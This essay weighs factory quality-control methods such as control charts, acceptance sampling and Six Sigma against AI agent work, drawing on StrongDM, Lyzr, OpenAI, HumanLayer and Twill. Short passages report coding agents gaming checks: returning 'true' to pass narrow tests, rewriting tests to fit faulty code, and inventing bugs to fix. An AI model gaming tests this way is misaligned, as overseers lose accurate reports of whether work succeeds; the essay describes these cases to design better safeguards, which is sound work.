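# Where manufacturing quality analogies break down for AI agent work

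## What factory quality control does and what it assumes

Statistical quality control means measuring a sample of what a process makes and using the results to judge the goods, the process or both. It began in American telephone manufacturing. According to the textbook chapter *SPC overview*, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories set out the idea of the control chart in a 1924 memorandum. Western Electric, which made Bell's equipment, taught the methods in its training classes, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming brought them to a much wider public in the 1950s.

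Firms now give office and engineering work to AI agents, and some of them want to control its quality the way factories do. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. Suppose a firm gives its agents 1,000 varied tasks a week, such as matching invoices to payments, working out why a web page loads slowly, and comparing insurance offers. The staff don't have time to read all of the results, so each week they pick 50 finished tasks at random and review them closely. How much they can learn from those 50 reviews about the other 950 tasks, and about next week's, depends on conditions that a factory usually meets without trying.

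### Four tools

A specification states in writing what an output must be, and a tolerance is how far the output may depart from it. A shaft with a specified diameter of 20 mm and a tolerance of 0.05 mm passes at 20.04 mm and fails at 20.06 mm. The US military specification *MIL-PRF-11264F* defines a defect as any nonconformance with specified requirements and classes defects by seriousness as critical, major or minor. Critical defects are those likely to endanger people or stop a major item from doing its job. The firm could write a similar specification for its invoice task, requiring that every payment either match an invoice to the cent or appear on a list of exceptions.

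A control chart plots a quality measure over time, with a centre line at the average and limits on either side that separate ordinary variation from signs of a change. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter that a process's people, machines and methods produce. Special-cause variation comes from something outside the process's normal working, such as a worn roller on a line that makes screws. Baldassarre, Boffoli and Caivano's *Statistical Process Control for Software*, which adapts the charts to software work, calls a process stable if only common causes are present, because its behaviour is then predictable within a certain range. Much of what a stable process makes can still be unusable, because the limits come from the process's own measurements and the specification comes from the customer. Western Electric's *Fundamental Principles* puts the share of bad product at about half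 when the specified maximum falls on the chart's centre line.

Acceptance sampling means judging a whole batch by inspecting a random part of it. The US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none would have risked failures in battle. In an example from Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, the inspector draws 100 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. Under this plan, a batch that is 4% defective passes about 79% of the time, and one that is 8% defective passes about 19% of the time. The plan therefore sometimes rejects tolerable batches (the producer's risk) and sometimes accepts intolerable ones (the consumer's risk). A smaller sample usually separates good batches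 from bad ones less sharply. If the imaginary firm passed each week's work whenever its 50 reviews found three defects or fewer, a week in which 8% of the work was defective would still pass about two times in five.

Built-in quality means preventing defects through the design of the work instead of finding them afterwards. Western Electric's examples of small changes that can bring quick improvement include an automatic timer and a magnet that holds parts in position during assembly. The firm's equivalent might be a payment form that will not submit without a valid invoice number. One reason to prevent defects is that emergency inspection to keep bad product from getting out almost never pays. Another is that inspectors who check every piece grow tired, and product that has passed a full inspection sometimes still has a surprising number of defects. Deming therefore made it a rule to stop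 depending on mass inspection. Raczynski's *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?* explains that once a process is stable and its normal variation lies within the specification, spot checks are enough to confirm that it has stayed that way.

### A control chart for the firm's reviews

Suppose that past reviews put the firm's defect rate, the share of outputs that are defective, at 2%. About 20 of the week's 1,000 results are then defective, and the reviewers can expect to meet one of them. The chart for a proportion, known as a p-chart, has its upper limit at

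p + 3·√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average defect rate and n the number of outputs in each sample. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* has the same expression with a minus sign for the lower limit. The square root is the standard deviation of the sample's defect rate, a measure of how far that rate typically strays from the average by luck alone. With p = 0.02 and n = 50 it comes to about 0.0198. Three times that is 0.0594, and adding the average of 0.02 gives an upper limit of about 7.9%. The lower limit would be negative, so the firm sets it at zero. Three defects in 50 reviews make 6%, which is inside the limit. Four make 8%, and the firm should go looking for a cause.

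The multiplier of three is a convention. For a measure that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the chance of a false alarm above the upper limit at 0.135%, or roughly one in 740. The chance is higher where inspectors expect few defects. NIST calculates it as 0.9% for an average of 0.8 defects per sample. The firm expects one defect per sample, so the chance for its chart is about 1.8%, or roughly one false alarm a year.

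Missed changes are the worse problem. If the defect rate doubled to 4%, the chance of finding four or more defects in any one week's sample would be only about 14%, so the firm would wait seven weeks on average for a signal. Larger samples help, and Western Electric's *Shop Applications* recommends samples large enough to contain about 4 or 5 defects on average, but it says this is often uneconomic when the defect rate is low. The firm would have to review 200 to 250 tasks a week instead of 50. Patterns across several weeks also help, and Western Electric's engineers treated eight successive points on one side of the centre line as evidence of a change.

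A signal on a control chart is only a reason to investigate. The agents may have become worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Western Electric tells readers of a p-chart to check whether people are still calling the same things defective. The method also works outside manufacturing. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, built a chart that accumulates small deviations over time and used it to detect when an image classifier's stated probabilities stop matching how often the predicted events occur.

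### Six Sigma and 3.4 defects per million

Six Sigma is a quality programme that Motorola developed in the 1980s, and its name has become shorthand for near-perfect output. Sigma (σ) is the symbol for standard deviation. In a six-sigma process, the specification limits lie six standard deviations on either side of the process centre. If the measurements follow a bell curve and the centre never moves, only about two outputs in a billion fall outside those limits.

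The number that people quote, 3.4 defects per million opportunities, is far larger because the programme's founders assumed that the centre does move. Bill Smith, the Motorola engineer who originated the idea, believed that a process typically shifts by about 1.5 standard deviations, according to the recollections of his colleague Mikel Harry on the trade site iSixSigma. After such a shift the nearer limit is only 4.5 standard deviations away, and the part of a bell curve beyond that point is 3.4 in a million. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, calculated the defect rates for lower levels with the same shift:

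| Sigma level | Defects per million opportunities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 308,770 |
| 3 | 66,811 |
| 4 | 6,210 |
| 5 | 233 |
| 6 | 3.4 |

The imaginary firm's 2% is 20,000 per million, slightly better than 3.5 sigma. Harry writes that the Motorola team used data from many kinds of electronic devices, so the 1.5-sigma shift had some basis there, but it is only a convention elsewhere. Weltman and Swink warn that a real process may drift by a different amount and that its results may not follow a bell curve.

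So low a defect rate is also hard to confirm by review. If the firm's agents achieved 3.4 defects per million, with each task counted as one opportunity, they would produce one defective result in about 294,000 tasks, or one in a little under six years. Reviewers who read 50 tasks a week would see one about every 113 years. A factory can support such a claim by measuring a dimension and calculating how far the whole distribution lies from the limit, but reviewers who can only mark a task right or wrong have no such distance to measure.

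### Five assumptions

The tools depend on five assumptions, though no tool depends on all of them.

1. **The same operation is repeated.** Raczynski's screw line takes in iron cylinders and puts each through the same machines. If the line began to alternate iron with brass, one chart would mix two processes, and its limits would widen until real changes in either were hard to see.

2. **Defects are roughly independent.** The formula for the limits is right only if one defective output makes the next no more likely to be defective. Suppose the 50 reviewed tasks were really 25 pairs, with both members of a pair always right or wrong together. The spread from week to week would be about 1.4 times what the formula gives, and false alarms would multiply.

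3. **Costs are comparable.** A defect rate counts each defect as one. That is a fair summary of the damage if most defects cost about the same, and a poor one if a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong account both add one to the total.

4. **A defect is recognisable from the specification.** Two inspectors with the same document and the same output should come to the same verdict.

5. **The process stays the same long enough to have a history.** The average on a control chart comes from past results, and manufacturers recalculate the limits after a known change. A history takes time to collect. Twenty weeks of reviews would give the firm 1,000 results and, at 2%, about 20 defects, enough to place the true rate only somewhere between 1.2% and 3.1%.

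| Tool | Repeated operation | Independent defects | Comparable costs | Recognisable defects | Stable history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and tolerance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Control chart | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance sampling | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Built-in quality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Helpful |

Control charts are the most demanding of the four. They don't require defects to have comparable costs, because they show a change in the defect rate whatever each defect costs, but the firm still has to decide how much the change matters.

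Acceptance sampling requires few assumptions about how a batch was made. It relies on a random draw instead of the independence that a control chart requires. The draw gives each item the same chance of selection, however the defects came about and however mixed the batch is. Western Electric cautions that the calculated probabilities do not apply without a random draw. The inspector does not need any record of the process, and Minitab's *What is acceptance sampling?* recommends the method for suppliers whose process quality is unknown. Because the calculation concerns only the existing batch, the result guarantees nothing about the next one.

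Acceptance sampling requires defects to do similar amounts of harm, since anyone who accepts a batch with three defects in the sample has agreed to tolerate more of them in the rest. Western Electric therefore had inspectors check every unit when a defective one might injure somebody. It also did this when production was new or very limited. Deming made a similar exception to his rule against mass inspection for cases where mistakes are inevitable but intolerable.

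Built-in quality depends mainly on repetition. A magnet that holds a part in place is worth its cost because the next part must be held in the same place. Designers can learn from past failures where to put such a device, though they can sometimes foresee a failure without any record of one. A specification, by contrast, can work for a single object, such as a bridge, as long as an inspector can compare the finished object with it.

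Agent work departs from each of these assumptions to a different degree, and people who run or study it disagree about what to do. Some think firms should run agents like a factory. The fullest version of this is the "software factory", an automated pipeline in which agents write, test and release software with or without human review. Others treat agent work as design, in which every task is a new problem and quality depends more on judgement about that problem than on control of a repeated process. A middle view is that firms should use each factory tool only where the work meets its assumptions.

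## The case for running agent work like a factory

Supporters of the factory view expect agents to make mistakes, so they try to make the process around the agents reliable. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if errors at different steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 36.6% of the time. Even at 99.9% per step, about one such task in ten goes wrong. They take from Six Sigma the lesson that "reliability emerges from process architecture rather than component perfection", and conclude that firms should assume individual runs will fail and build systems that tolerate those failures.

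*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a guide by a member of the AI team at the software company StrongDM, calls the agent "just one machine on the line". The factory is the whole line, which includes how work arrives, which tools the agent may use, what counts as proof and when the line stops. *The Factory Model* (2026) adds that a factory needs precise inputs, because dozens of agents working from a vague specification will each go slightly wrong in a different way.

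The idea of running software work like a factory predates AI agents. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) traces the term "software factory" to Bob Bemer's 1968 paper on the economics of program production. It says that the hope of making software by a repeatable, measurable process has mostly gone unfulfilled since then, partly because ideas are hard to mass-produce. Supporters think agents have changed this, and some now speak of a "dark factory", named after plants that can run with the lights off because only robots work there.

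### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed an AI team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules: humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. McCarthy traces the project to a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model in October 2024. Errors from earlier models had piled up over a long coding run until the software collapsed, but long runs with the new model began to improve the software.

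StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the work as a loop:

1. A person supplies the seed, which may be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase.
2. Agents write the software.
3. The software goes through trials that imitate real use, from start to finish, as closely as possible.
4. A sample of the results goes back to the agents, which revise the code.

The loop ends when the software passes a set of trials that the agents have not seen, and keeps passing them.

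The team first tried ordinary tests, which are small programs that check whether code works as intended. McCarthy reports that the agents soon took shortcuts. Code that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing anything useful. Tests usually sit in the same codebase as the code they check, so an agent can also rewrite a test to match its own faulty work. And much of StrongDM's software contains language models, whose answers vary from run to run, so a fixed pass-or-fail test is too rigid.

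The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a finance folder, get a manager's approval and open the folder. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agent can't see them and tailor its code to them. Researchers similarly test a model on data held out from its training. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares using these hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

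A language model judges the results, and the team measures quality by "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the team runs 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge approves 1,940 of the 2,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. In a factory, the other 3% would be the defect rate, and the language model would be the inspector. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a builder and an inspector of the same kind may have the same blind spots.

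This many runs would hit the usage limits of the outside services that StrongDM's software works with, and some would be dangerous to try on live systems. The team therefore had its agents build working copies, which StrongDM calls digital twins, of six services: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. To keep a copy faithful, Taylor required that the popular software libraries written for the real service also work with the copy. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and, according to StrongDM's *Techniques*, can replay a run under exactly the same conditions.

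Repeating runs many times avoids the small-sample problem that the imaginary firm faced. With 1,000 independent runs instead of 50 reviews, the upper limit on its control chart would fall to about 3.3%, and the chance of noticing a doubled defect rate would rise from 14% to about 85%. StrongDM could collect that many runs in less than an hour. However, the runs measure only how the software performs in the written scenarios, so they are worth little if customers do things those scenarios don't cover. The StrongDM guide also acknowledges that a twin can gradually diverge from the service it copies.

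The guide sets a narrower scope for a factory than McCarthy's two rules suggest. It recommends starting with one tedious job, such as updating a software library or patching a known security hole, because such work has predictable inputs and an obvious test of success. It dismisses "build any feature" from any request as a demo. Its main example is a bug-fixing line, which a colleague nicknamed "the Exterminator". The line first decides whether a report describes a real bug, then tries to reproduce it. If it can't, it leaves a note and changes nothing. Otherwise, an agent edits the code and repeats the reproduction after every edit until the bug no longer appears. The line then packages the change with evidence from before and after.

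According to the guide, stopping without a change must count as a valid result, because an agent that must always produce something will invent a bug and fix it. When a run fails, the engineer should repair the part of the line that let it fail instead of adjusting the instructions until that one run succeeds. For example, if the agent lacked context, the engineer should fix how the line collects information, and if the software passed its scenario but still broke, the engineer should strengthen the scenario. This approach, called built-in quality, is worthwhile only if the same kind of job recurs.

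Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the twins and a crowd of simulated users. His account is evidence that the system exists and runs, but it doesn't show how good the software is. McCarthy gives neither a satisfaction score nor a defect rate. Willison also had doubts about cost. By McCarthy's yardstick, a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

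### The Six Sigma Agent

Lyzr, which sells tools for building AI agents, published the Six Sigma Agent in January 2026. Its system repeats the work itself, rather than the tests as StrongDM does. A planning model first splits a task into atomic actions. An action is atomic if it can't usefully be any smaller, someone can check its result objectively, and it has only one correct output. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, the system checks a vendor's invoice for $47,832.15 against a service agreement. The planner splits this task into eight actions, such as extracting the line items, checking the maintenance fees and adding up the discrepancies.

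Each action then goes through four steps:

1. The system runs the action five times, on different models where it can. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, all of them small and cheap.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system groups the answers whose numbers are close. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" end up in the same group.
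3. The largest group wins if it holds at least 60% of the answers. If it doesn't, the system adds four more runs and counts again, up to a maximum of 13 runs.
4. A language model picks the best answer from the winning group, and later actions use it as their input.

On the invoice, all runs gave the same answer for each of the first six actions. On the seventh, one run added up a column incorrectly, which made the vote 4–1, and four extra runs brought it to 8–1. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

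The mathematics behind the vote is simple. If each run is wrong with probability p, and runs fail independently, the chance that most of n runs are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = ⌈n/2⌉ to n

where k is the number of wrong runs, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For five runs at 5% error, the chance of exactly three wrong answers is about 0.113%, and the chance of four or five adds another 0.003%. The total is about 0.12%. Five runs of a model that errs 5% of the time are therefore more reliable than one run of a model that errs 1% of the time. Patel and colleagues report that the system still costs 80% less than expensive reasoning models. Because the runs happen side by side, it takes only about 47% longer than a single run.

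They report results for processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. The last column below shows the result of their formula for the same number of runs.

| Runs per action, each with 5% error | Reported defects per million | Defects per million by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| Up to 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 (all 13 runs every time) |

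The rate of 3.4 defects per million was probably calculated rather than counted. Patel and colleagues write in an appendix that their defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and they don't say how many actions they tested. To demonstrate that rate by counting, with 95% confidence, they would have needed about 880,000 actions without an error. But the formula doesn't give 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target. Thirteen is the smallest odd number of runs for which the formula gives a lower rate.

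The rule for adding runs also doesn't match the examples. Under the rule as written, the system accepts a 3–2 vote because the winner has exactly 60%, but in the examples it adds runs after votes of 3–2 and even 4–1. If the system accepts three wrong answers that agree, the error rate stays near 0.1%.

Patel and colleagues state that the calculation assumes runs fail independently, each run is right more than half the time, and failed runs don't converge on the same wrong answer. They measured the correlation between runs' errors, where 0 means runs fail together no more often than chance and 1 means they always fail together. It was 0.42 for runs of a single model and about 0.08 for runs of models from different companies. Even at 0.08, their formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, however many runs the system adds. Other researchers have since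 tested how independent the errors of models from different companies are.

The method is also limited to tasks with one correct, checkable output. The imaginary firm's invoice matching would qualify, but its comparison of insurance offers might not, since two sensible people can rank the same offers differently. Patel and colleagues call the system less suitable for creative and subjective tasks, and for tasks that are hard to split up. In their tests, voting failed only when an action was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had.

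The votes can be useful even if the defect rate is wrong. In the customer-support example, one request reported a security hole, and the runs split 3–2 over whether it was critical or merely high priority. Four more runs made it 6–3 for critical, and the split prompted a human security review. A firm that can't read all its agents' work could use disagreement between runs to decide which results to read, instead of choosing all 50 at random.

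### Rework, review and shared improvements

The wider argument for the factory view, which does not depend on either system, starts from the observation that all work, human or automated, varies in quality and needs correcting. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* offers some evidence from a company where agents write about 70% of proposed code changes and fixes are the most common type of change, at 40%. Some fixes respond to new user requests, so the figure is not a defect rate, but a factory manager who saw that much rework would look for its causes in the process.

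A second argument is that people can't read everything agents produce. Programmers submit a change to a codebase as a "pull request", which normally waits for a colleague's approval. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on software teams, and reports that Anthropic has launched a set of agents to review them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Anthropic's own coding tool, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At PostHog, people still skim at least 80% of agents' pull requests, a weaker check than the full inspection that Western Electric's engineers already distrusted.

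*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI dealt with the same problem. Three engineers, later seven, built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced about 1,500 pull requests, and the engineers' capacity to check the product became the bottleneck. The team made human review optional and equipped the agents to do more of the checking. An agent can now start its own copy of the product, reproduce a bug, fix it and record videos of the product before and after the fix.

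Supporters also point out that an improvement to a shared pipeline benefits every task that later passes through it, while a human reviewer who catches an error usually corrects only that one output. Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards into automatic checks, with instructions for the agent in the error messages on how to correct the fault, and had other agents regularly look for violations. Lopopolo says such rules "apply everywhere at once". StrongDM's *Gene Transfusion* describes a similar practice, in which engineers point an agent at a working solution in one program so that it can reproduce it in another.

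Faults spread in the same way. Lopopolo found that Codex copies existing patterns in the codebase, including poor ones, so quality drifts. The case for running agent work like a factory is therefore strongest where the checks are good and the tasks are alike. A file-naming rule helps with every later change to the code, but it wouldn't help with the next insurance comparison.

### Results since

StrongDM and Lyzr both sell products and benefit if customers believe that agents can work reliably without supervision. OpenAI likewise sells the agent that Lopopolo's team used. Lopopolo estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, and reports hundreds of internal users. But Lopopolo gives no defect rate and says that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will stay over years. StrongDM's May 2026 guide gives no figures, though its author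 hoped to write about results six months later.

Other teams have since adopted the idea. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes an open-source software factory that works unattended for hours at a time. The team behind it, which makes tools for building agents, uses it for much of its daily engineering and built a Rust version of its own product with it. This shows that a factory can produce working software, but not how often that software is defective. At least one factory has failed. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer ran it for about four months without anyone reading the code, and now argues against the approach.

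The most informative figures come from Twill, a two-engineer hiring marketplace that does not sell software factories. Cate (2026) reports in *Is the software factory working?* that agents write most of Twill's code and automatic checks decide what gets through. Between April and September 2026, the number of pull requests rose 24-fold. The share for new features fell from 66% to 16%, while the share for tests, checks and other safeguards rose from 12% to 36%. Pull requests for features therefore increased about sixfold and those for safeguards about 72-fold, so much of the extra output went into controlling the quality of the rest.

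Cate mainly measures reliability by counting hotfixes, which are extra same-day releases to fix serious problems. Twill needed about ten in August and one in September. The drop is encouraging, but about half of August's hotfixes came in the week of a launch. Without that week, the drop is from about five to one, which could be luck. October's first hotfix came by the sixth.

Twill's safeguards also slowed it down. The median pull request stayed open for 3.5 hours in September, up from 1.2 in August, partly because database changes, which get more human review, had become more frequent and more complex. Cate accepts the delay because incidents are extremely burdensome for a team of two, and expects the system would need rethinking with even one or two more developers.

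## The case that agent work is design, not production

Antony Marcano, a software engineer, argued in 2026 that software had factories long before agents arrived, and that agents don't work in them. In mechanical engineering, he notes, engineers create a design and manufacturing turns it into a product. Source code is part of the design. It describes a program's structure, rules and behaviour, but nobody can use the program until an automated build pipeline has compiled the code, joined the parts, tested the result and packaged it. Software teams have had such pipelines for decades, and they often run with nobody watching, so they are already dark factories. Agents write the code that goes into the pipeline, so they do design work, as engineers do.

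Marcano compares agents to parametric design, a feature of mechanical engineers' drawing software. The engineer states constraints, for example that the holes in a bracket must stay 10 mm from its edge, and the software generates a part that satisfies them. He admits the comparison is loose. The drawing software gives the same part every time for the same inputs, whereas an agent may write two different programs from the same instructions. That difference would be variation to remove on a production line, but in design both programs may be good.

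### Reeves and Binder

In *What Is Software Design?*, the programmer Jack Reeves (1992) argued that only source code qualifies as a finished software design. In engineering, a design is finished when a separate manufacturing team can use its documents to build any number of copies without further help from the designers. Diagrams and written plans for software don't meet that standard because they leave decisions for programmers to make as they write the code. The building is therefore done by the compiler and linker, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run.

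Building in this sense costs almost nothing, and Reeves thought this explained how programmers behave. Bridge engineers run simulations and test scale models in wind tunnels because they can't keep rebuilding the bridge to see whether it stands. Programmers can rebuild as often as they like, so they build, test and revise. On this view, testing and debugging refine the design, and frequent revision is not a failure. Reeves wrote that no industry would accept a rework rate above 100% in manufacturing, but that nobody expects an engineer to get a design right the first time.

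Reeves's argument implies that a firm should read its quality figures differently, because many of the fixes at PostHog would be a normal part of design and not a sign of a faulty process. Faults also spread differently in software than in manufacturing, since an error in source code is present in every copy of the program, while a worn roller spoils some of the screws on a line.

Reeves treated his premise as an assumption and said he might not be able to prove it. In a 2005 sequel, *What Is Software Design: 13 Years Later*, he wrote that he had expected an expert to rebut him and that he had not changed his mind. Walden Mathews wrote on *The Source Code Is The Design*, a C2 Wiki discussion page for programmers, that Reeves had not convinced him that the code is the design and not the product.

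Whether agent work is called design or production matters less than it seems, because engineers test designs too. StrongDM's hidden scenarios fit Reeves's account well, because agents build a program cheaply, try it out and revise it. The two views differ on whether the results of many different projects should be plotted on one chart.

In *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?*, Robert Binder (1997) concluded that Six Sigma does not work for software quality. He distinguished six sigma as a parameter in statistical models of manufactured goods, including computer hardware, from its use as a slogan that suggests high quality.

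The parameter is hard to calculate for a program because the calculation needs a quantity that varies by degrees, a tolerance limit on that quantity and many units of the same item. A factory making thousands of shafts can measure the diameter of each one against a tolerance limit. But a firm needs only one piece of code to calculate sales tax, and that code has no dimension comparable to a shaft's diameter.

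Counting defects per million opportunities doesn't require a physical dimension to measure, such as a diameter, but somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines divided into 50 functions, and five of the functions contain one bug each. Counting every line as an opportunity gives 5,000 defects per million, or about 4.1 sigma, while counting every function gives 100,000 per million, or about 2.8 sigma.

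Other critics focused on repetition. The blog post *software is not like 6 sigma* (2007) contrasted software development with a company that makes 350,000 doughnuts a day and fully understands what it is making. In C2 Wiki's *Six Sigma Discussion* (2003), a worker at a maker of special-order electrical panels asked how anyone can assess sigma "when you're making one of something". Another contributor agreed that a single data point is useless but said there are ways to collect more.

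The causes of software defects are also harder to find. ADTmag's *Six Sigmas not for everyone* (2004) points out that a defect may come from an ambiguous customer request, an incomplete specification or a poor programmer, and that a team would have to investigate hundreds of defects one by one. The column still finds some merit in the exercise. Hong and Goh (2003), in *Six Sigma in software quality*, proposed a framework for adapting the programme to software, so Binder's verdict did not end the dispute.

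### Well-made work that nobody wanted

A program can be free of bugs and still be a waste of money. Noah Brier, in Every's *After automation* (2026), says the most insidious failure of agents' software work is building features, products or whole systems that don't fit what the company is trying to do. Suppose the imaginary firm asks its agents to speed up expense claims. They build a dashboard that shows managers every claim awaiting approval, although most of the claims are too small to need approval. A reviewer looking for bugs would find none, and cutting the agents' defect rate from 2% to zero wouldn't make the dashboard any more useful.

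Brier therefore thinks "software factory" is the wrong metaphor. Six Sigma helps a car maker stamp out the same door panel every time, but a software company has to keep changing its product and make sure everyone's work still fits together. He finds a closer match in Andy Warhol's Factory, the New York studio that produced art in quantity to Warhol's vision.

StrongDM's satisfaction score answers only part of this objection, because it can reach 100% on scenarios that describe the wrong dashboard.

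Brier's essay is short, though, and has no figures on how often agents build the wrong thing. He grants that optimisation may suit the writing and testing of code. His complaint is about choosing what to build, which car factories don't do either. Ford's designers decide what a door should look like before the factory stamps any panels.

### What happened when HumanLayer stopped reading its code

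Dex Horthy's *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026) describes a software factory from the inside. Horthy co-founded HumanLayer, which made a workspace where engineers plan and review coding agents' work. In July 2025 the company let agents write its code and stopped reading it.

Eventually a fault appeared that the agents couldn't fix, even with better prompts, research and attempts to reproduce it. A person had to dig through code the team had stopped reading about three months earlier, while the site was down and users were angry. Horthy now believes agents start to struggle with a codebase after three to six months, given how fast they add to it. YouTube Summaries, a site with machine-written digests of interviews, dates the end of the trial to November 2025, when rewriting the code had become cheaper than fixing it.

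Horthy's diagnosis is that models can't keep code maintainable without a good deal of human steering. Code is maintainable if a programmer can change one part without breaking others. He traces the weakness to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a problem many times and developers adjust it to make the successful behaviour more likely. To show what counts as success, he uses a problem from SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of test problems that resemble training tasks. A program called fastlane crashed because it did not check for a missing value. The evaluation goes as follows:

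1. The model receives the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed the bug. It sees neither the human's fix nor the new tests.
2. The model writes its own fix.
3. The evaluator undoes any changes the model made to the test files, so that it can't succeed by disabling a test.
4. The evaluator runs the old tests and the new ones. The model scores one if they all pass and zero if they don't.

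In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says maintainability "has no fast oracle", a phrase he borrows from the engineer Addy Osmani to mean that there is no quick source of right answers. A poor structure may cause problems only months or years after the training exercise has ended, when they are hard to trace back to one decision. During training, a clean fix and a clumsy one both score one. Horthy blames this for habits in models, such as wrapping code in error handling that it probably doesn't need.

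Horthy concludes that a better pipeline can't fully solve the problem. He argues that review agents can raise the minimum standard, but a model able to recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place. This last claim is the weakest step in his argument, because people often recognise a bad structure that they failed to avoid, and OpenAI's Codex team turned some of its standards into automatic checks.

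The missing training signal may also become available. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from Cognition, uses tasks that span several pull requests and has a model judge code quality. SlopCodeBench introduces requirements in stages to test whether a model can add new behaviour without losing the old. Dex Horthy published his own comparison of models on SlopCodeBench in October 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*.

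The trial is one firm's experience. In his talk, Horthy gives no defect counts and doesn't describe the tests HumanLayer relied on. The agents ran on models from 2025, and he believes later models are little better at keeping code in good order but admits he can't prove it. StrongDM, whose rules also forbid people to write or review code, formed its team in the same month and reports that the method works. The two teams' checks may have differed in quality, or StrongDM's troubles may have come later or gone unreported.

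Horthy also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which links heavy use of AI to 54% more bugs per developer and 243% more incidents, such as outages, per pull request. These are associations, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. The incident figures are also hard to reconcile. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by only 58%, which would mean that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, yet it also reports that engineering output rose. Perhaps the averages cover different teams.

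Horthy also had a commercial interest in the rival method he recommends, which HumanLayer's product supported. In this method, people first agree on what the software should do, how its parts fit together and how the code inside each part is laid out. Agents then write the code and people read it. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review. His commercial interest changed in November 2026, when Factory, a maker of coding agents, announced that it was buying HumanLayer, and Horthy joined its staff. Factory's chief executive discusses a coming "dark factory" in Sequoia Capital's *Factory’s Matan Grinberg*.

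### When variation is worth paying for

Factories try to reduce variation, but Donald Reinertsen, who writes about the economics of product development, argues that design work can profit from it. Slides by Reinertsen & Associates (2012) give the example of a financial option, which lets its holder buy something at a fixed price but doesn't require it. The option costs 2, and the fixed price is 50, which is also the average market price. If the market price rises to 60, the holder gains 8 after paying for the option. If it falls to 40, the holder doesn't buy and loses only the 2.

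If prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the average gain is about 2, which just covers the cost. With a standard deviation of 15, the average gain is about 6, which leaves a profit of about 4. The average price is the same in both cases, but wider swings raise the average gain because the holder collects on the high prices and ignores the low ones.

Work that often fails can still be worth paying for. *high probability of failure* (2023) retells Reinertsen's example of a newsboy who makes 50 cents on each paper he sells and loses 25 cents on each one he doesn't. A paper with a 60% chance of going unsold still earns him 5 cents on average, so he should stock it.

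Agents make this kind of bet cheap, since a firm can ask for ten attempts and keep only the best. Suppose a firm wants a new sign-up page and can choose between two ways of producing one:

| | Steady process | Varied process |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an attempt | Always $10,000 | $50,000 one time in ten, otherwise nothing |
| Average value of one attempt | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Average value of the best of ten | $10,000 | About $32,600 |

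The last figure comes from the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each attempt costs $500, ten varied attempts make an average profit of about $27,600, compared with $9,500 for a single steady one. A quality manager who counted worthless pages as defects would record 900,000 defects per million for the varied process, even though it is more profitable.

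The Six Sigma Agent also repeats its work, but it keeps the answer most runs agree on, so it would discard the one outstanding page.

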